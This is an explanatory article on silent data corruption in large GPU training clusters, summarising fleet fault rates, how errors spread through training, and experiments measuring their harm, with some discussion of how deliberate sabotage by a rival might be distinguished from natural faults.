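# Silent data corruption in large GPU fleets and telling sabotage apart from faults

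## What silent data corruption is and why intent is hard to see

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. For example, a processor multiplies two numbers and returns the wrong product, which the program then uses. This happens in ordinary server processors and in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which companies train large AI models. It is rare on any one device, but a large training run keeps tens of thousands of devices busy for weeks or months. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs, cites an estimate that Google had an SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models. These natural faults make sabotage hard to recognize. A state that wanted to slow a rival's AI work could covertly corrupt the rival's computations and hope the victim blamed a faulty chip. A victim who suspected sabotage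 would first have to rule out a hardware fault. There is no publicly confirmed case of a state doing this to GPUs.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has had many cases of naturally occurring silent data corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that occurred while engineers were training a language model. The loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the training text, suddenly jumped. The engineers restarted from the same saved copy of the model and the loss jumped again, much as it would with a bug in the code. Runs 3 and 4 then had no spikes, which made the engineers suspect the hardware. Runs 5, 6, 8 and 9 spiked again, but at completely different steps, whereas a coding error would typically cause a spike at the same step each time. The engineers halted the training, took the suspect machines offline and confirmed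 that one of the GPUs was defective.

Developers at ByteDance usually look for a software bug first, since hardware faults are rare, and can spend days or weeks searching before they rule out software and turn to the hardware. In a second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated a single matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a different faulty GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but on rare occasions the GPU returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they trained a small test model on the same GPU fifty times under identical settings, only one run went wrong, so a test of one or even ten runs would most likely have missed the fault.

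Hardware can also spoil a computation through a crash or a detected unrecoverable error, but both alert the operator immediately, whereas SDC does not. In a crash, the program ends abnormally, for instance because it tried to access memory it may not use. In a detected unrecoverable error, the hardware or software detects a problem and stops the program. SDC can cause a crash later, but the error message is then misleading. In another ByteDance incident, a GPU miscounted some data items, the program allocated a buffer of the wrong size, and the run stopped several lines later at code that was correct. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines SDC as a symptom of hardware faults, a useful term because a symptom does not by itself identify its cause.

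### How the problem came to notice

Most system software assumes that a processor either works or stops. Two papers in 2021 made that assumption hard to maintain, though both were about central processing units (CPUs) rather than GPUs.

The first came from Facebook, now Meta, where a data-processing system was losing files. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced the loss to core 59 of one machine's CPU. Before decompressing a file, the software calculated its size with a power function. Core 59 always gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². The software treated files with a calculated size of zero as empty and never wrote them to the output. The machine's logs showed no errors. To find the faulty instruction, the team had to cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to 60 that still reproduced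 the error. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of CPUs with silent errors.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021) call a core "mercurial" if it passes its manufacturing tests but later begins to miscompute. The defect is often in one component of the core, so a small change to a program can greatly change the machine's reliability by sending work to that component or away from it. A software update can therefore appear to have caused a fault that was already in the silicon.

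### Where the faults come from

Earlier research had concentrated on errors caused by radiation. A particle from a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a healthy chip without damaging it, which engineers call a transient fault. The errors Dixit and colleagues found were reproducible and far more common than the radiation models predicted. Core 59 had a permanent fault, a lasting defect that only particular numbers exposed. An intermittent fault is also a lasting defect, but it causes errors only some of the time, even when the same circuit repeats the same work.

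Sources use these terms differently. Lei and colleagues call every fault that recurs on the same device permanent, even if it appears only now and then. Meta, in a later account of its AI hardware, uses "transient" for faults that depend on load, such as a device overheating. A transient fault leaves an investigator nothing to examine, while the other two kinds leave a chip to test. But a faulty chip can still pass tests. One GPU at ByteDance, which a diagnostic tool had flagged for a memory fault, passed every offline test immediately after a reboot. A month later the corruption returned, and the tool reported the same fault.

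Lasting defects have ordinary causes in manufacturing and ageing. Manufacturing leaves some transistors imperfectly etched, so they need more voltage than their neighbours and some signals arrive late enough to flip a bit. Many of these chips fail factory tests, but others pass and then fail after weeks or months of use. Ageing causes more defects, especially in the busiest circuits, which wear fastest. According to the vendor's analysis of ByteDance's GPUs, repeated intensive computation gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance until they produced wrong results. Zheng and colleagues found that 40% of their cases first appeared around a year after deployment.

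Each signal in a chip has to settle before the next clock tick. Designers allow some spare time for this, but a weak circuit that meets the deadline in a factory test may miss it at a different voltage, clock frequency or temperature. Training runs hardware close to its limits and can activate latent defects that, according to *LLM-PRISM*, factory stress tests would probably miss. Some of the conditions behind natural faults, such as voltage and clock frequency, are also settings that a person can change.

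### Why error-correcting memory does not help

Servers already guard against corrupted data with an error-correcting code (ECC), which adds a few check bits to each stored word. Each check bit records whether a certain subset of the data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. When the hardware reads the word back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it, and the hardware flips it back. *The Adventure of the Errant Hardware* (Elsen, Hawthorne and Somani, 2023), an account of faults at the AI start-up Adept, describes the usual version, which repairs one flipped bit and halts the program if it finds two.

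ECC protects very well against radiation-induced errors. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion device-hours for unprotected on-chip memory, or one failure per device in a little over two years. ECC cuts the failure rate a thousandfold, to one in a little over two thousand years.

But ECC protects a value only while it is in memory. If a processor multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 5, the memory computes check bits for 5, stores it, and later returns it without detecting an error. The circuits that do the multiplying have much less protection. ECC can also miss errors in stored data. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a number between one stage of training and the next, and ECC reported no error.

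Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in hardware exceptions, performance counters, status registers, clock frequencies or thermal limits. The number of ECC errors was also unrelated to the corruption. An investigator who checks the logs afterwards will find that they look like those of a healthy machine.

### How one wrong number reaches every machine

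A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, in which each entry of the output is a sum of many products. The numbers that training adjusts, the parameters, run to hundreds of billions in the largest models. Training repeats a single loop. Each machine runs some of the training data through the model and computes a gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the data. The machines then average their gradients, as teaching material from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) sets out. With N machines the average is

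g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and each machine uses g to update its own copy of the parameters. For very large models, engineers also split the model itself across GPUs, so that the machines depend on one another within each step as well. Every so often the run saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and of the running totals that guide the updates, from which engineers can restart.

The averaging spreads one machine's error to all of them. If the first machine reports g₁ + e instead of g₁, every machine receives g + e/N. With 10,000 machines, a small e becomes negligible, but an error as large as the one in ByteDance's faulty multiplication would still be enormous after the division.

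Where an error occurs in the training loop determines whether comparing the machines can reveal it. If a machine miscalculates its own gradient, all the machines receive the same wrong average and make the same wrong update, so their copies of the model still match. If a machine makes an error during the update, its copy differs from the rest, and comparing checksums (short fingerprints of the parameters) will reveal it. Adept added such a comparison and expected to find an occasional machine that differed from the others, but once, about a third of the machines shared one checksum and the other two thirds shared another.

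The same error could not plausibly have struck that many machines independently. Elsen and colleagues traced it to how the machines share their sums. The machines form a logical ring, and each passes finished portions of the total to its neighbour, which overwrites its own copy with them. A number corrupted on one link therefore reaches every machine further along the ring, so a fault in one place looked like a coordinated change across a third of the cluster.

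### Was it hardware, was it deliberate, and who did it?

An operator facing a strange result has to settle these matters separately, and with different evidence.

Whether the hardware was at fault is the easiest question to answer. The basic method is deterministic replay, which means running the same computation again under conditions that should give identical bits and looking for a difference. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Parallel processors do not always add in the same order, so two healthy GPUs can produce slightly different results. Adept's engineers kept the order fixed, ran the same job on every machine, and found the faulty one within 1,000 seconds. After they replaced it, training ran for weeks without the earlier failures. A mismatch on replay is strong evidence of a hardware fault, but it is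 not conclusive. Lei and colleagues had one alarm that looked like silent data corruption but came from a bug in the training software, which had read invalid input and then written outside its allotted memory.

Replay can identify a GPU that miscomputes, but it can't show whether the chip left the factory with a weak transistor or someone weakened it later, for example by altering its voltage settings. Natural faults also produce most of the obvious error patterns that might suggest sabotage. Some faults are selective, such as the one in core 59, which failed on 1.1⁵³ but not on 1.1⁵², roughly as a hidden trigger would behave. Others produce regular errors. In one of ByteDance's cases, the wrong entries in a large matrix lay at fixed intervals, mostly in groups of four, because one matrix unit on the chip was defective.

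A hardware fault can set off a check designed to detect tampering. In April 2024, the data-security company Rubrik (2026) began to see failures in the authentication check that shows whether anyone has altered its encrypted data. The cause was one CPU instruction that sometimes gave the wrong answer on one cloud machine.

Errors that look random do not rule out sabotage either, since a saboteur who wanted to stay hidden would try to make them look that way. Identical errors on many machines at once are more suspicious, but they can also have an innocent cause if the machines share a design, a production lot, a firmware version or, as at Adept, a ring. Evidence of intent has to come mostly from something other than the errors themselves, such as firmware that does not match the manufacturer's, a voltage setting that nobody on the staff admits to changing, or a record of access.

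Evidence of tampering, such as altered firmware, would still not identify the culprit. Designers, factories, shippers, data-centre staff and remote administrators all have some access to a GPU or its software, and any of them could have made the change, as could an intruder using their credentials. A rival state may have a strong motive to slow a competitor, which is a reason to investigate it, but a motive does not show that the state or anyone else caused the fault deliberately.

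In practice, investigators often stop once they have found the faulty hardware. An idle cluster is expensive, and in the experience of Zheng and colleagues, the most useful response to an incident is to remove the suspect machines from the training job quickly and confirm the fault offline. Their procedure ends with identifying a defective GPU and making a decision about its repair. To learn whether someone had tampered with the GPU, an operator would also need to preserve the firmware, settings and access records before the repair began.

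## How often GPUs in service compute wrong answers

The most direct count of wrong answers from working GPUs comes from ByteDance. Lei and colleagues built checks into the company's training software and ran them for 35 million GPU-hours. The checks confirmed 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three caused visible training failures, such as the loss turning into NaN ("not a number"), the value stored when a calculation has no valid result. In the other fifteen, training continued with corrupted numbers.

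The software reported an incident only after two runs of the same calculation gave different bits, so few of the 18 should be false alarms. Each incident also recurred on the GPU where it first appeared, seconds to days later. Cosmic rays would not keep hitting the same chip, so Lei and colleagues attribute every incident to a lasting defect.

### Records from Meta and Google

Meta counted only the events that stopped a training job. Its engineers logged 466 interruptions in 54 days while training the Llama 3 language model on 16,384 GPUs, and 419 of these were unplanned. They attributed six of the 419 (1.4%) to SDC, 148 to other GPU faults and 72 to GPU memory. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the project, lists SDC among suspected rather than confirmed hardware problems, so the count of six rests partly on the engineers' judgement.

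*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a later Meta job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Of these, 37 (5.5%) fall under "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption", a category that also includes NaN errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so each bad server stopped the job about five times on average. Finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

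Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, called TPUs (tensor processing units), rather than on GPUs. The estimate of an SDC event every week or two comes from *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's report on the first of these models. Zheng and colleagues cite the estimate as an observation, but the report states it as an expectation. The report also doesn't give the number of chips, so nobody outside Google can convert the estimate into a rate per chip.

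*Gemini 2.5* (2025) has firmer numbers. During that training run, Google's system immediately repeated any step whose measurements looked suspicious. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those turned out to involve hardware corruption, or roughly one step in 6,700 overall. Google does not give the length of a step, but at 20 seconds, about the average in Meta's large jobs, a corrupted step would occur about every day and a half. One bad chip could account for several of them. The team found no hardware fault behind the other 94% of the suspicious steps, which suggests that a healthy run also produces odd-looking events.

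### Putting the records on one scale

If a fleet has one incident per H GPU-hours, a cluster of N GPUs will average one every H / (24 × N) days. For ByteDance, H is 35 million divided by 18, or about 1.9 million. The Llama 3 job used 54 × 24 × 16,384 ≈ 21 million GPU-hours, so its H is 3.5 million.

Salpekar and colleagues do not give GPU-hours for the later Meta job, but they report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 678 interruptions would take about 295,000 server-days. Assuming eight GPUs per server, which is common, that is about 57 million GPU-hours.

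| Fleet | What counts as an incident | Incidents | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per incident | Average gap on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Corruption confirmed by repeated calculation | 18 | 35 million | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Job interruption put down to SDC | 6 | 21 million | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| Meta, later job | Job interruption from SDC or other numerical errors | 37 | about 57 million | about 1.5 million | about 6 days |

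The last row of the table is a rough estimate. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 eight-GPU servers would mean one every 50 minutes. Either the servers held fewer than eight GPUs or the failure rate rose with the size of the job. If the servers held fewer GPUs, the job used fewer GPU-hours and its SDC rate was higher than the table shows.

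The incident counts are too small to show that ByteDance's GPUs were twice as bad as those that trained Llama 3. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for ByteDance's rate, based on 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, is one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million GPU-hours. For Llama 3, with six incidents in 21 million GPU-hours, it is one per 1.6 million to one per 9.6 million. The two ranges overlap heavily, and the true uncertainty is larger because repeated incidents on one GPU are not really independent.

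The definitions also differ. The 419 Llama 3 interruptions exclude any silent fault that never interrupted the job. If ByteDance had counted only visible training failures, it would have had three incidents, or one per 12 million GPU-hours, and Llama 3's rate would look worse. That difference could again be due to chance.

An operator planning for lost time would use the incident rate, but one defective GPU can spoil a run many times, so the rate of faulty devices is a better guide to how often another chip will go bad. ByteDance found one faulty GPU per 2.7 million GPU-hours, and Meta's later job had one faulty server per roughly 8 million GPU-hours.

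The rate also changed during ByteDance's deployment, with 13 incidents in the first half and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, which is plausible, though chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. If the two halves had equal GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million, the same as the Llama 3 figure. The average of eight days between incidents therefore probably combines an early period with more frequent incidents and a later one with fewer.

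On 100,000 GPUs, ByteDance's overall rate would mean an incident about every 19 hours. Meta already runs jobs of nearly that size.

Meta has also reported about one SDC fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the radiation-induced bit flips of the past. Meta does not say what period this covers, so the figure is hard to compare with the others. ByteDance's result is at least of the same order of magnitude. If all 35 million GPU-hours had come from 10,000 GPUs, the size of the company's large jobs, the deployment would have lasted about five months and found 1.3 faulty GPUs per thousand.

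### Faults the records miss

All these counts include only detected faults, so the true number must be higher. To limit overhead, Lei and colleagues applied some of their checks to only a sample of calculations. They also searched for missed faults by replaying whole training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU this way, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that the checks did not cover. Another GPU set off six warnings within a month and may well be defective, but the offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce any error on it, so the fault remains unconfirmed.

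Zheng and colleagues report that a separate diagnostic system found 40 defective GPUs at ByteDance. They do not say how many GPU-hours the system covered, so a rate cannot be calculated. Some of the 40 may also be among the 13.

Counting the symptoms of SDC does not show how common it is either, because other problems cause the same symptoms. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, recorded 148 incidents with NaN values in three months, across about 778,000 training jobs. They give root causes for four NaN incidents in the largest jobs, which used more than 2,000 GPUs. Three came from the infrastructure, a category that includes storage and other systems as well as GPUs, and one came from the users' own code. Zheng and colleagues introduce the problem of SDC with a larger number from the same work, 6,096 "implicit errors", but 5,506 of those were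 jobs that hung and 442 were jobs that slowed down.

None of these teams tested for sabotage. Lei and colleagues classed an incident as a hardware fault if it recurred on the same GPU, but tampering could also cause recurring errors on one GPU. The physical evidence of natural wear is limited. Zheng and colleagues give only a couple of sentences to the chip vendor's finding that electrical resistance had drifted.

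The rates cover corruption from every cause, but it is reasonable to treat most of it as natural. Companies in two rival countries, using different chips, all report the problem, and the two companies that give usable figures have broadly similar rates. For sabotage to explain most of the corruption, someone would have had to attack all of these companies to about the same degree. However, a few deliberate cases among several dozen natural ones would not change this pattern, and nobody has looked for them.

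### What natural faults look like

Zheng and colleagues closely examined 23 of ByteDance's defective GPUs. Ten had failed an offline test that ran real training workloads, and the other 13 were found when they disrupted a training job. Because the sample includes only GPUs that engineers caught, it probably contains too few of those with the rarest or smallest errors.

The faults appeared at very different ages. Of ByteDance's confirmed cases, 25% showed up in testing before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% around a year after deployment. These are round shares of a few dozen cases at most, so one or two chips would shift them by several points. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) similarly reports that the errors usually come from hidden defects that emerge only under certain conditions or after enough stress. It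 is therefore not unusual for a GPU to start miscomputing after a year of good service. Once a GPU starts to miscompute, its error rate usually climbs. Zheng and colleagues caution that the timing will vary with the GPU generation, the cooling, the intensity of the work and the maintenance policy.

Most of the defects affected only some operations. The first detected error was in ordinary matrix multiplication on four of the 23 GPUs. It was in a routine for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, on another four, and in attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to one another, on three. The remaining 12 GPUs were split evenly among six other routines.

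The errors also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs with matrix-multiplication faults in six formats. One GPU failed only on 32-bit numbers and another only on 64-bit numbers. The other two failed on both and on two further formats. All four were correct in the 16-bit formats that training mostly uses. The researchers suggest this is because circuits for high-precision arithmetic are larger and so have more places for a defect. That may be right, but Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose matrix unit failed in a 16-bit format, while other circuits in the same part of the chip handled the same inputs correctly.

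Even the right operation in the right format may not trigger a fault unless the numbers fall in a certain range. Lei and colleagues took a multiplication that had gone wrong, scaled its inputs up and down, and found errors in some ranges but never in others. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar test on three GPUs using 32-bit numbers. Two made errors at every input size, and the third made them only in certain ranges.

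The size of the errors varies just as much. One of those three GPUs was off by less than a thousandth, which later calculations can easily absorb, while other defects produced enormous errors. Dixit and colleagues found that the wrong answers from the Facebook processor core behind the lost files also varied in precision, and that the core sometimes returned a non-zero result where the correct one was zero.

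Many natural faults are intermittent. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had first triggered the alarm, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. The ByteDance GPU that passed all its tests after a reboot and failed again a month later fits this pattern. If someone had updated the firmware at the time of that reboot, the update would have seemed to fix the fault, and the later failure might have looked like a new attack.

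Standard monitoring did not distinguish the defective GPUs from healthy ones, but a simple timing test would have exposed at least one of them. That GPU got every 64-bit multiplication wrong and took fifty times as long as normal on each one.

The two ByteDance studies disagree about whether memory causes these errors. Zheng and colleagues say that memory was not a source in the cases they describe, because ECC protects it. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to GPU memory that had flipped a bit without any ECC alarm. They reproduced no corruption from the network, which they think is better protected. The start-up Adept, however, traced a spreading error to the transfer of numbers between its machines. Network corruption seems to be less common than faulty arithmetic, but one company's record is not enough to treat network corruption as suspicious.

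### When many machines fail alike

So far, each fault has been confined to a single chip. Zheng and colleagues describe the defective GPUs at ByteDance as rare and independent of one another. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs with independent faults would have two or more incidents on the same day only two or three times a year. Simultaneous faults in dozens of GPUs would almost certainly have a shared cause.

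That cause could be an attack or a mistake by the manufacturer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several machines fail for one shared reason. The best-documented examples are in Intel's CPUs.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor was giving slightly wrong reciprocals of large prime numbers. He spent months ruling out his own software and the other parts of the machine. The Pentium computed quotients two bits at a time, using a table built into the chip to choose each step. Five table entries that should have been 2 were 0. Most divisions never used those entries, but when the chip divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

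Intel and IBM disagreed sharply about how often users would encounter the Pentium's division flaw. Intel estimated that it affected one in nine billion divisions of random numbers and that a typical user would meet it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, estimated that a heavy spreadsheet user could meet it every 24 days. The companies had made different assumptions about how many divisions a user performs each day and which numbers are divided. Estimates of GPU fault rates have the same problem, because a defect that depends on the data will show up more often in some workloads than in others.

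Every Pentium with the flaw made the same mistake on the same division every time, so comparing two of them would not have revealed the error. Nicely needed an older processor with a different design to see that the Pentium was wrong. Deterministic replay on identical GPUs has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle a case in which every copy is corrupted in the same way. They would then use machines already known to be good and the vendor's tests.

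Failures in Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors, released in 2022 and 2023, had a common cause that was much harder to recognize. Users reported crashes, often in games. Some games displayed a message about insufficient video memory, which suggested a problem with the graphics card instead of the processor. RAD Game Tools, which makes widely used software for decompressing game data, found that decompression was failing because the processors were unreliable.

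In July 2024 Intel announced that an error in its microcode, low-level processor code that the manufacturer can update, was causing the chips to request too much voltage. In September it explained that high voltage and heat aged a circuit that carries the clock signal, and the chip then needed a higher minimum voltage to work correctly. Some motherboards worsened the problem with power settings beyond Intel's guidance. Intel released new microcode and extended the warranty by two years, but the update could not repair a chip that had already aged.

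The Pentium flaw had produced identical errors from the first day. The voltage problem wore chips out at different speeds, depending on how people used them, so a single mistake in the microcode looked like many unrelated faults. A saboteur who could alter a processor's voltage requests might produce much the same pattern. The microcode was Intel's official release, which pointed to an accident. An investigator comparing it with the manufacturer's version would have found no difference.

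Neither case involved GPUs, and the records from ByteDance, Meta and Google include no design error that silently corrupted results on many GPUs at once. They do include milder problems with a shared cause. Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug was causing a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting new data. These failures were not silent, and automated systems detected and removed the affected servers. During the Llama 3 job, training speed across the cluster varied by 1–2% with the time of day, because the midday heat affected the GPUs' voltage and clock frequency. Someone who saw only the speed might have suspected interference on a daily schedule.

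ByteDance had locked the clock frequency of its GPUs, but Wan and colleagues noticed that a training job was running more slowly than it should. They found that a diagnostic program from Nvidia, the GPU manufacturer, had removed the lock, after which the GPUs ran at a lower frequency. No engineer had meant to change the setting. Without a record that the diagnostic had run, an investigator would have found a slower cluster and an unexplained change to the clock frequency, which covert degradation could also produce.

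## Experiments on how much corruption harms a training run

Fleet records show how often GPUs miscompute, but not how the errors affect the finished model, because engineers usually remove the bad machine and restart from an earlier checkpoint. To measure the damage, researchers have trained models on machines known to be defective or deliberately introduced errors on healthy ones, which is called fault injection. Most of these runs produced a model about as good as a fault-free one. The errors that did serious harm usually, though not always, left visible signs, such as a jump in the loss. Searching for a faulty GPU can also cost more than the damage its errors cause.

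### What one flipped bit does to a number

The effect of a flipped bit depends mostly on its position. A common format for training is bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If E is the exponent field read as a whole number from 1 to 254, and F is the fraction field, a positive number has the value

value = 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.75, E is 126 and F is 64, since ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. Flipping a single bit gives these results:

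| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000001 | 0.754 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 1000000 | 1.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 1000000 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.75 changes it to the next number bfloat16 can represent. Ordinary rounding causes errors of up to half that size. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies 0.75 by 2¹²⁸. If the number were 1.5, the same flip would fill the exponent with ones, a pattern reserved for infinity and NaN.

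An exponent flip can also shrink a number. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *TrainSDC*. Flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero) multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit is 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit is 1. A 6 with its highest exponent bit flipped becomes about 1.8 × 10⁻³⁸, practically zero. Small numbers tend to have more zeros in the exponent, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. In 0.00009, a plausible size for a gradient entry, four of the eight exponent bits are 0. Flipping one of them multiplies the number by 4, 16, 256 or 2¹²⁸.

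Natural defects seldom produce the most extreme values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated permanent faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU running 63 small test programs. Only 1% of the 600 million corrupted values were infinity or NaN. About half were zero, often because a fault in the control circuits stopped a calculation and left the output memory in its initial state. In a real training run, that memory might hold old data instead. The remaining errors affected the low-order bits more often than the exponent, and fewer than 40% of them changed just one bit.

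One defect can still corrupt many numbers. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks.

### Why training absorbs many errors

Training is already noisy because each step estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data. A slightly wrong gradient still points in roughly the right direction, and the next step starts from wherever the parameters have ended up. In a cluster, averaging gradients across machines also dilutes one machine's error.

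Zheng and colleagues tested this tolerance at ByteDance by randomly changing 10% of the values in a model's calculations during training, by either 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from an unmodified run's by less than 0.1, or under 5%, and the difference became harder to see over the next 6,000 steps. A single faulty GPU in a large cluster would corrupt far fewer numbers. But the researchers tracked only the loss and the size of the gradient, so the test doesn't show whether the corruption made the model less capable.

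Engineers usually guard against very large errors with gradient clipping, which limits the gradient's overall length, or norm. If the norm G exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies every entry by τ/G. This prevents one enormous number from changing the parameters drastically. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, saw gradient norms rise from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹ after they injected faults. Clipping such a gradient to a norm of 1 also shrinks its correct entries to almost nothing. If the norm is infinite, τ/G is zero and the model learns nothing from the step. One bad GPU in a data-parallel cluster could therefore waste a step's work on thousands of healthy ones.

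A corrupted gradient can also affect later steps through the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter updates. The widely used AdamW optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter, which Altenbernd's team set as follows:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

Here g is the new gradient entry, and the parameter moves by an amount proportional to m/√v. A bad gradient mostly disappears from m within a few dozen steps, but its contribution to v takes about 700 steps to halve. While v is inflated, that parameter learns more slowly. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, one corrupted gradient made v infinite, so m/√v became zero and training stalled.

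Invalid numbers (NaNs) spread faster than other corruption because adding or multiplying with a NaN gives another NaN. One NaN in the averaged gradient reaches every machine in the same step, so training software commonly skips the update when the loss is NaN. A few skipped steps do little harm, but a fault that constantly causes NaNs can stop the model from learning.

### Training on machines with real defects

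The most realistic evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. In this study, researchers at Harvard and Amazon Web Services obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud platform's SDC tests, paired each with a healthy server, and ran the same training on both. Healthy servers gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

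The researchers trained a model similar to Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, for 2,500 steps. In one version of the experiment, they copied the healthy server's parameters onto the faulty one after every update, which isolated the error made in a single step. The faulty server's gradient never differed from the correct one by more than 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm, and on 12 of the 15 faulty servers the difference stayed below 2%. Some individual numbers inside the calculation were wrong by enormous factors, but they were rare or had little influence on the gradient.

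In another version, the researchers let the errors build up. The loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but their parameters drifted steadily apart. One server computed correctly for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Servers with frequent errors drifted about as fast as servers with rare ones. The researchers concluded that once an error slightly changes the course of training, training itself widens the difference.

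This drift may be harmless, since training on the same data in a different order also changes the parameters. The team checked this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set, CosmosQA, 14 of the 15 faulty servers produced models that scored between 89.7% and 90.8%, compared with 90.8% on a healthy server. Their answers differed from the healthy model's on at most 6.2% of the questions, while reshuffling the training data on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers. On a set of science questions, several faulty servers changed more answers than reshuffling did, but none of them scored lower than the healthy server.

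The fifteenth server produced a model with zero accuracy on CosmosQA. Its loss spiked near the end of the run, leaving no time to recover. Loss also spiked on two other servers, but in the middle of the run, and training recovered. The fifteenth server's model for RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, also scored zero. These were the only two ruined models out of 90, and anyone who tested them would have noticed.

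Some effects look larger in this experiment than they would in a big cluster, because every calculation ran on the defective server and no healthy machines diluted its errors. Others look smaller, because 2,500 steps is short for pretraining and the sample included only defects that the platform's tests had caught.

### Controlled faults in small models

Fault injection lets researchers choose when and where errors occur, whereas real defects are unpredictable. Altenbernd's team flipped bits in the inputs to matrix-multiplication instructions on a single GPU. In a 60-million-parameter model trained for 1,000 steps, flips in the sign and fraction bits made no measurable difference. Only exponent flips raised the loss or produced NaNs.

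The final loss also depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, it was 4.30. Flipping one high exponent bit at every step raised it to 7.38, at one step in ten to 4.77, and at one step in a hundred to 4.33. At one step in a thousand, the loss was again 4.30.

The team then trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted between one and five steps. The final loss rose by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 respectively. Healthy runs reached the same loss 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues chose a damaging part of the calculation and bits that rarely caused NaNs, so their result is closer to what an informed saboteur could achieve than to the effect of an average natural fault.

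*LLM-PRISM* covers a much wider range of faults. Researchers, most of them at Nvidia, used the design of the company's H100 GPU to simulate lasting defects and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They replayed these patterns in 7,664 training runs of GPT-2, an older language model, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which acted as if defective.

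The researchers judged the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. They counted a run as unharmed if its perplexity was within 1% of the fault-free value, because healthy runs varied by that much. Between 57% and 76% of runs were unharmed, depending on the model and number format. The smaller model gave these results:

| Number format | Unharmed | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
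|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These percentages depend on the fault rates the researchers chose, so they don't measure how likely a natural defect is to ruin a run. In these experiments, the number format affected how visible the harm was. With FP8, a fault usually either did nothing or crashed the run, so a saboteur would have had few ways to do hidden damage.

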